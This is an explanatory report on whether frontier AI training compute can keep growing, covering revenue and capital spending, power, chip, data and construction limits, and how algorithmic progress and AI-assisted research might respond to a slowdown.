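Using today's technology giants as a guide, Nesov estimated that AI could earn the winning companies around $100 billion a year without getting much better. Anthropic is already close to that. AI has also improved a lot since he wrote, so his estimate for 2025-level AI may still have been right, but the larger market he had in mind for better AI is now more relevant. That market is some share of the tens of trillions of dollars the world spends on labour.

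#### How much revenue would the systems need?

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). PYMNTS reports that its adjusted operating margin was 11% and that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute. That works out to almost $10 billion spent on compute in the quarter, up from a reported $3 billion or so in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

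Suppose that a company needs $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, and that it spends as much on serving customers and other work as on its main training system. If the system costs K and the company spreads this over L years, the yearly revenue it needs is

R = 1.7 × 2 × K / L

| Cost of the training system | Revenue needed per year, cost spread over four years | Revenue needed per year, cost spread over two years |
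|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | $120 billion | $240 billion |
| $770 billion | $650 billion | $1.3 trillion |

Nvidia brings out a major new generation of chips about every two years. Chips stay useful for closer to four years, since a company can use an old training system to serve customers.

The $140 billion system looks affordable. Spreading its cost over four years would require annual revenue about 50% above Anthropic's October run rate. The company's 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion is well above that requirement, though below what would be needed to spread the cost over two years.

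Even in the easier case, a company would need about eight times Anthropic's current revenue to afford the $770 billion system. Its revenue would have to almost double every year to reach that level by the end of 2029, which is slower growth than the trend in *AI in 2030*. Raising the money in time would be harder. The company would need most of it before 2030, perhaps in 2028, when even on target it would be earning less than a third of the required revenue. Lenders and investors would have to count on revenue continuing to grow that fast.

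Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. This averages roughly $108 billion a year. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, supporting that spending would take about $184 billion of revenue a year, more than twice the October run rate.

Anthropic is therefore relying on much more growth, which may not come. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter and that investors cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. The run rate had passed that figure by the end of October. But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, notes that the filing also warns growth could slow sharply.

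#### How much can the whole industry spend?

The AI industry as a whole is closer to the limits on its growth than a single company, which can increase its revenue quickly by taking a larger share of the market. JPMorganChase puts capital spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 and cites projections of more than $600 billion for 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the total to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. That would be almost 1% of gross world product and about 3% of US GDP. It would also be about eight times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, although much of the capacity serves other companies and other kinds of AI.

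The large cloud companies do most of this spending, and they now use most of their operating profits for it. To keep raising it by 70% a year, they will have to get more of the money from borrowing or from new AI revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow faster than the industry for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that once the two companies' share stops rising, growing their compute fourfold a year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's gross world product.

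Epoch AI concludes that rising spending could drive fast growth for longer only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Without that, revenue can postpone the slowdown by a few years but can't prevent it. The slowdown could be gradual, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, and the new chips are better than the old ones.

### What happened to Nesov's forecasts?

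Nesov's estimate of what the 2026 chips could do has proved fairly accurate, but he expected OpenAI to use more of them in a single run than it did. He assumed 400,000 to 500,000 chips at Abilene, enough for 4e27 FLOP. According to reported figures, GPT-6 Astra used about a quarter as many chips and a quarter as much compute.

Nesov soon became less confident that a 5 GW training system would be built by the end of 2028. In a comment under the original post, he wrote that there was too little talk of 5 GW sites to be sure anyone would build them on time. He thought a 2 GW system was more likely in 2028, with 5 GW following between 2029 and 2031. He added that the 1 GW systems of 2026 had not been obvious in 2023 either. Later in 2025, OpenAI announced several sites totaling about 7 GW, which Nesov took as further evidence against a single 5 GW system by the end of 2028.

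By mid-2026, Nesov was projecting training runs of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, 2e28 for those of 2028 and 2.2e29 for those of 2031. The 2028 figure is less than half the 5e28 in his original post. At equal precision the cut is even larger, because the new projections assume less precise 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chips can do at least twice as many operations per second.

The new projections also have a different shape, with compute growing about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and then 2.2-fold a year until 2031, which is slower than before but well above 1.4-fold. For the 2031 model, Nesov assumed that a company could use about 11 GW for training by the end of 2030. This would cost about $440 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt, the rate implied by his 2025 estimate for a 5 GW system. He originally expected spending to level off at around $140 billion unless AI became a transformative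 success, but his more recent figures imply that it will triple from that level before leveling off.

### From overhang to shortage

For now, the leading AI companies seem more worried about getting chips than about raising money. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several of them feared they had spent too little on compute. Some had not expected demand to rise so fast, and others had failed to secure enough power, chips or data centre leases. Only a few months earlier, people had been talking about an AI bubble and wasted investment.

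Newman calls this the move from a compute overhang to a compute crunch. He attributes it mainly to AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A software engineer who runs many agents can use more computing in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. AI companies have responded by tightening usage limits and charging heavy users more. Rental prices for H100s, which had been falling as the chips aged, started to rise steeply. This suggests that old chips can earn money for longer than most people had assumed, which would help anyone trying to pay for a training system.

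In Second Thoughts, Newman cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. He says the conventional wisdom is that AI will be using most of the capacity for making advanced chips by 2030, and that computing capacity will then be unable to keep growing at the current rate. He does not expect progress to stop, because companies are building new chip factories and finding more efficient algorithms. AI may also help design better chips.

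When supply is short, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices. Epoch AI estimated in May that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If a company doubles its budget while prices rise by 30%, it gets only 1.54 times as much computing.

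## How far can power, chips, data and construction times carry the growth?

Developers cannot fund a larger training run if suppliers have no more chips, memory or electricity to sell. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much suppliers could deliver by 2030 and concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, or GPT-6 scale, would probably be feasible by then. That would keep training compute growing about fourfold a year. Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for one.

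### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI looked separately at electric power, chip production, training data and the delays that build up inside very large runs.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 | 30 |
| Power across several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 | 100 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 | 50 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,300 |
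| Delays inside the run | 3e30 to 1e32 | 30 |

The overall estimate of 2e29 FLOP lies within the ranges for power, chips and data, so any of these could still keep training compute below that level. Epoch AI thought power would probably limit growth first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling, networking and other overheads count, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. That leaves

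27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

or about 6 GW. To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that ordinary computing would need 60 GW of it. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, it could use about 8 GW.

The main constraints on chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into a single unit. Every leading AI chip needs both. Epoch AI expected them to limit growth in chip production to between 30% and 100% a year. In its median projection, one company could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a single training run by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

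Delays matter because some training steps must happen in order. Data passes through a model's layers one after another, and the model has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. A bigger model has more layers and needs more data, so its minimum training time rises however many chips the developer buys. With 60 million tokens per batch and 120 microseconds per layer, the largest run that fits into nine months is about 6e31 FLOP. Communication between servers adds delay and can lower this to about 7e30 FLOP. Both figures are far above GPT-6 scale, so this limit is unlikely to matter before 2030.

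### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 analysis. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025, as much as Epoch AI had projected for AI in the United States alone in 2030. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counts 65 GW of data centres of all kinds operating in the United States and 58 GW under construction. If half of that construction were finished, the country would pass the 90 GW that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

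Building more may get harder. Developers started work on 8.4 GW of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than in the second. The drop may have been temporary, since October was the second-biggest month on record. But nine states, with 41% of planned US capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

Contracts are also well ahead of construction. OpenAI has reached its goal of 10 GW of US capacity, originally set for 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The company signed contracts for 3 GW of that in 90 days, so much of the total can't be running yet.

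Individual sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, as the largest in operation, with about 1.0 GW of power for computing hardware. The largest planned site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is due to reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. That is in the lower half of the 1 to 5 GW range that Epoch AI gave for 2030.

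Expected completion dates for data centers have moved both later and earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, but the current estimate is over half a year later. The date for Meta's Hyperion site has moved from late 2029 or 2030 to 2028.

The forecast of better energy efficiency looks about right. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, and its hardware should draw about 1.6 GW. A seven-month training run of 2e29 FLOP at 40% utilisation would need 13.5 million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 6 GW at Hyperion's efficiency, matching the 2024 estimate. No site under construction comes close to 6 GW, so a company would have to build a larger one or link several together.

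Chip production is also at least on track. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and, at the current pace, will hold about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate of 100 million chips for one training run implied a world total of nearly 400 million in 2030. If the number of chips keeps doubling every nine months, it will pass that total in 2029.

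However, there may not be enough power to sustain that pace. Another 180 million H100-equivalents would need about 80 GW at Hyperion's planned efficiency, or about 150 GW at that of Colossus 2, currently the largest operating site by computing power. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world to add only about 90 GW of AI data centres by the end of the decade. Either chip growth will slow or the IEA's projection is too low.

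The weakest part of Epoch AI's 2024 analysis is probably its assumption that a single training run could use 26% of the available chips. GPT-6 Astra used about 1.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If no company puts more than 5% of the available chips into one run, Epoch AI's median chip limit falls from 9e29 to less than 2e29 FLOP, even if factories produce as many chips as Epoch AI expected.

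### Training across several sites

Developers could get around the shortage of very large sites by spreading a training run over many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre-optic ring would connect the sites.

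Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes part of each batch, and calculates how the parameters should change. The sites then combine their results before starting the next batch. The run is practical only if this exchange takes much less time than the computing.

Epoch AI's example is a 5e28 FLOP run that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens over 100 days. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has about 1.8 million batches, and each takes about 4.8 seconds to process. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the changes for 72 trillion parameters takes longer, but with a connection of 6 petabits per second the whole exchange fits into about 220 milliseconds per batch, which adds at most five days to the run. The connection would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building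 the data centres.

The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI estimated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from smaller experiments, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. A batch of 63 million tokens would take less than 0.3 seconds to process, so a 220-millisecond exchange between sites after each batch would make the run about 80% longer, unless the sites could communicate and compute at the same time.

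Companies have already tried distributed training on a modest scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network of large sites for distributed training. But in June 2026 Epoch AI still described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon and said they had been demonstrated only below the frontier.

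Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can. Long network links can fail, permits for cables across state lines are complicated, and a new training method might need faster communication than separate sites could provide. But US requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to split their largest runs between sites once they exceed about 10 GW. The recent shift towards reinforcement learning and generating training data helps, because both are easier to divide between sites than pretraining.

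### Why longer runs stop helping

A company that can't get more power or chips can train for longer on the chips it has, up to a limit that Epoch AI expects to be about nine months.

Suppose that a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If these improve at a combined continuous rate k, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to

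L × e^(−kL)

This is greatest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that price-performance improves 1.35-fold, which gives

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years

or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends widens this to between 6 and 14 months. Run length would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers may stop training runs well short of 8.6 months, because the last few months add little. By the same formula, a 4.3-month run achieves 82% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run. Doubling the length doubles both the raw compute and the time the chips are occupied, but increases effective compute by only 21%. On the reported figures, Astra's training would have taken about four months at 40% utilisation.

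Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then need more power at once. Epoch AI assumed a run of more than 300 days when it claimed in 2024 that a 5 GW campus could support 2e29 FLOP. Doing the same training in 100 days would need about three times the power.

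Slower progress elsewhere would make longer training runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, for example, the best length for a run would rise to about 12 months, because developers would gain less by waiting to start.

### The supply of training data

The largest known text datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion. How large a run this supports depends on how many tokens the model needs for each parameter. With r tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND gives the number of tokens needed:

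D = √(rC/6)

Epoch AI used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found to be best. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens are enough for about 8e28 FLOP of training compute.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that today's models need far more data. Most are sparse, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but requires more data per active parameter. Measurements from January 2025 suggest that a model with one in eight parameters active needs about three times as much data per active parameter as a non-sparse model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as much. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3, which is not sparse, so Nesov estimates 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter for these two levels of sparsity.

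| Training run (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | At 120 per parameter | At 240 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e27 | 115 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5e28 | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2e29 | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

For a sparse model, even the smallest of these runs would need more text than all of Common Crawl, a public web archive with an estimated 240 trillion tokens before filtering. The filtering used to create FineWeb, a popular dataset drawn from that archive, removed about 85% of the tokens.

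#### Repeating data

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In experiments from 2023, repeating a dataset up to five times worked almost as well as having five times as much new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. The largest datasets disclosed by early 2025 contained about 40 trillion tokens. Five repetitions would stretch these to 200 trillion, half of what a sparse 4e27 FLOP run needs. A 5e28 FLOP run would need 100 trillion good tokens repeated 14 times, which Nesov thinks probably wouldn't work well. A run at GPT-6 scale would need to repeat them 28 times.

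One commenter doubted that the 2023 results apply to such large datasets, because the experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A much larger dataset may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so a model might learn less from repeating it. Nesov replied that repeating good text can still be better than adding bad text. In one of the experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it.

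#### Images and video

Epoch AI estimated that the internet's images and video could add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens of text. That figure assumes that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens, though plausible values run from 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much video improves a model's reasoning. These uncertainties are a large reason the data estimate spans more than three orders of magnitude.

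That estimate also assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At Nesov's ratio of 240, the same data would support training runs with only a twelfth of the compute, and the range would drop to between 5e27 and 2e31 FLOP. Data could then limit growth before power does, though developers could respond by training less sparse models, which need less data but more compute to reach the same performance.

#### Data that models produce

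Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more text, and a developer can use a lot of compute on a limited number of these tasks.

In 2025 Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning could replace pretraining. He cited a study in which models solved more problems on the first try after reinforcement learning than before it. With enough attempts, however, the original models solved more than the trained ones. The crossover came at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Nesov expected the question to be largely settled by 2028. Evidence since then points away from a low limit on what reinforcement learning can add. Satariano and colleagues report that in May 2026 an AI system solved a mathematical problem that had defeated experts for 80 years, though this doesn't show how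 much of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

Models can also write training data for other models. This is most promising where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can generate many answers and keep the good ones. Epoch AI suggests that a model using ten times as much compute to reason through each answer may produce output as good as that of a model with ten times the training compute. It speculatively estimates that generating a full dataset this way would take about as much compute as training the next model on it.

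If generating training data works, a shortage of text would roughly double the compute a run needs. Compute takes about five months to double when it grows fivefold a year, but two years when it grows 1.4-fold, so running out of text would cause a much longer delay if growth had already slowed. Generating data may not work outside fields with reliable checks, because errors in the data can accumulate and make later models worse.

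### Construction times

Larger systems also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

| Main step | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
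| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument depends on how investors behave. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see how much money the products make before deciding whether to continue, because the returns are too uncertain to fund a thousandfold expansion at once. As lead times lengthen, investors have to wait longer to see the returns from each expansion.

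OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, a total that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times delays this to about 2035. The lead time itself grows by less than two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, but the delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

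Observed construction times fit the middle of the table. Gigawatt-scale sites take between just over a year and 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Some companies have been much faster; xAI, for example, built the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days.

So far investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI assumed. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buying capacity years before it knows what the products will earn. Epoch AI acknowledged that investors might learn to judge returns before a product's release, perhaps from better benchmarks. It also thought that lead times could increase by half as much as it estimated. The physical delays remain even if investors stop waiting, but a company can overlap them by ordering early enough.

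Training runs can avoid this slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of a company's computing power. The lead-time argument applies to the company's total, most of which does other work. Astra probably used around a tenth of OpenAI's chips. If OpenAI's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and its largest run grew fivefold, the run's share would double every year, to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. At 80%, little would be left for customers or experiments. This is roughly why Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for only another one or two years after the company's total slowed.

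### Which limit comes first?

Memory is currently the tightest physical limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded. TSMC's packaging capacity has grown about 2.2-fold a year since the end of 2023, faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. High-bandwidth memory then ran short, and all three major suppliers have effectively sold out. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects this shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

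AI companies can't get much more memory or packaging by outbidding other industries, because the four largest AI chip designers already took over 90% of the supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Those designers used only about 12% of the most advanced processor production, so they can still expand there.

That room will shrink as AI grows. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview that the main constraint by 2030 will be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips. Each gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 3.5 of these machines, according to notes on the interview by Kandek (2026). About 300 are in use, and ASML ships about 70 a year, which may rise to a little over 100. By 2030 there could be enough machines to make about 200 GW of AI chips a year, but only if they made nothing else. That limit is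 about five times the 38 GW of data centres that US developers started in the past year.

Patel does not expect US power to be a problem. Epoch AI has moved towards this view since 2024, and argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The IEA is more worried. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines take five, so a turbine ordered today would arrive after 2030. Companies have proposed 70 GW of power plants at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction.

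Memory will probably limit the total supply of computing through 2027. After that, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either power or advanced chip production as the next limit. Data is less likely to stop growth outright, because developers can use extra compute to make up for some of the missing text. The more immediate obstacle to a single training run of GPT-6 scale is that it would need about 6 GW of the newest chips working together, while the largest site under construction will have 2.3 GW.

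## Do better algorithms keep coming when compute growth slows?

Chips, power and budgets limit raw compute, but effective compute also grows when developers find better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, they would make up for part of a slowdown in raw compute. Their progress might slow too, because researchers use a lot of compute to find and test new methods. But AI systems now do some of that research, which could speed it up.

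### How fast have algorithms improved?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually measure how much more capable models have become, estimate how much of that improvement is due to compute growth, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes the effects of better training data and any errors in the compute figures. Those figures have been scarce since 2024.

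The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, 2.7-fold a year, covers only pretraining and only the task of predicting text. A simple check gives a similar rate of about 2.5-fold a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more similar figures, threefold a year from a study of falling prices and about fourfold from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

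Some newer estimates also cover training after pretraining. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. Whitfill and his co-authors estimated how much adding compute lengthens the time horizon when methods stay the same, and attributed the remaining growth to algorithms. They estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

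The highest estimate of algorithmic progress is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how fast the least training compute that any model has used to reach a given level of capability falls. The lowest estimate, in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is only 1.6-fold a year, with the amount of data and the size of the model held fixed.

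| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining at small scale | 1.5× |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.7× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Software tasks, including later training | 3.5× |
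| Epoch AI | All stages of training | Several-fold, possibly 10× or more |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60× |

Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. Distillation, for example, helps developers catch up but doesn't by itself advance the frontier. Threefold a year is a reasonable middle value for the frontier until 2025. The figures of 1.5 and 1.6 may better indicate the progress that would remain if models stopped getting bigger.

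### How large would the slowdown be?

If raw compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Nesov expects growth in raw compute to fall to 1.4-fold a year if spending stops rising.

If algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year. That is 0.62 OOMs, so progress slows by a factor of

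ln 12 / ln 4.2 ≈ 1.7

Algorithmic progress might instead slow in the same proportion as compute growth, which would fall from 0.60 OOMs a year to 0.15, or 24% of its old rate. Algorithmic progress would then fall from 3-fold a year to 3^0.24 ≈ 1.3-fold. Effective compute would grow only 1.8-fold a year, and progress would slow by a factor of about 4.

| Scenario | Raw compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Slowdown | Years for a 1,000-fold increase |
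|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | – | 2.8 |
| Algorithms hold | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Algorithms fall to Gundlach's fixed-size rate | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.2× | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 4.1 | 11 |
| Milder slowdown, algorithms hold | 2.2× | 3× | 6.6× | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Milder slowdown, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.2× | 1.9× | 4.1× | 1.8 | 4.9 |

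The last two rows use the 2.2-fold growth that Nesov now projects for 2028 to 2031. At that rate, progress slows about as much under the pessimistic assumption about algorithms as it does under the optimistic one with 1.4-fold growth.

### Why algorithms might slow down too

Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the other 90% went to experiments. Chinese companies and the developers of the open OLMo 3 models seem to have had similar ratios. If a company with this split stopped growing its total compute, cancelling every final run would give it only about 11% more compute for experiments.

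Scale matters as well as quantity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and others, describes capability as a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

A better method can raise b, which adds the same amount of capability at any level of compute, or raise k, which makes the line steeper, so developers with more compute gain more. The paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that only b changes. In 2024, Ho and colleagues considered a similar scale dependence but left it out because their fits to published results suggested it was negligible.

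By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes from experiments that most of the gains came from methods that help much more at large scale. It warns that limits on compute could make such methods harder both to discover and to benefit from.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms keep up, capability on this scale grows 16-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, capability can grow at most 1.96-fold a year in the long run. The exponential growth rate again falls by a factor of 4.1.

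They also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. If so, a slowdown would presumably lead researchers to put more effort into methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute, and past experience would be a poor guide to how many such methods exist.

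### A forecast that depends only on compute

Whitfill and colleagues turn the pessimistic case into a forecast. They start with two assumptions:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first line, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second line describes research, where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much more progress a company gets from more of it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

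Dividing the second line by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, and so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, this leads to

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

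To check that s is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's training data matched its size. The estimated slope, 0.454, means that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence. The curve also seemed to flatten slightly at the top.

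Whitfill and his co-authors estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that growth then stays at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches the easier milestones before growth slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

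The forecast leaves out the transition, and algorithmic progress could take a few years to adjust fully to slower compute growth. If compute growth fell suddenly from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year and λ were 1, algorithmic progress would fall from threefold a year to about 1.8-fold after one year and 1.5-fold after two, according to the equation for research.

Since the paper appeared, time horizons have grown faster than its baseline, so its absolute dates are probably too late. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of compute spending, so progress may still depend on compute growth despite the faster pace.

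#### What the forecast leaves out

Whitfill and his co-authors assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so their equation for research has no term for researchers. This assumption rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves algorithms and the better algorithms make AI better at research on the same chips. They say the model applies only until such a loop begins, if one does.

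When they also include human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding people makes little difference. But in that calculation, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems count as researchers, the research workforce can grow much faster than that.

### AI that does AI research

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human staff or compute. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a faster one.

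They put the first quantity at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

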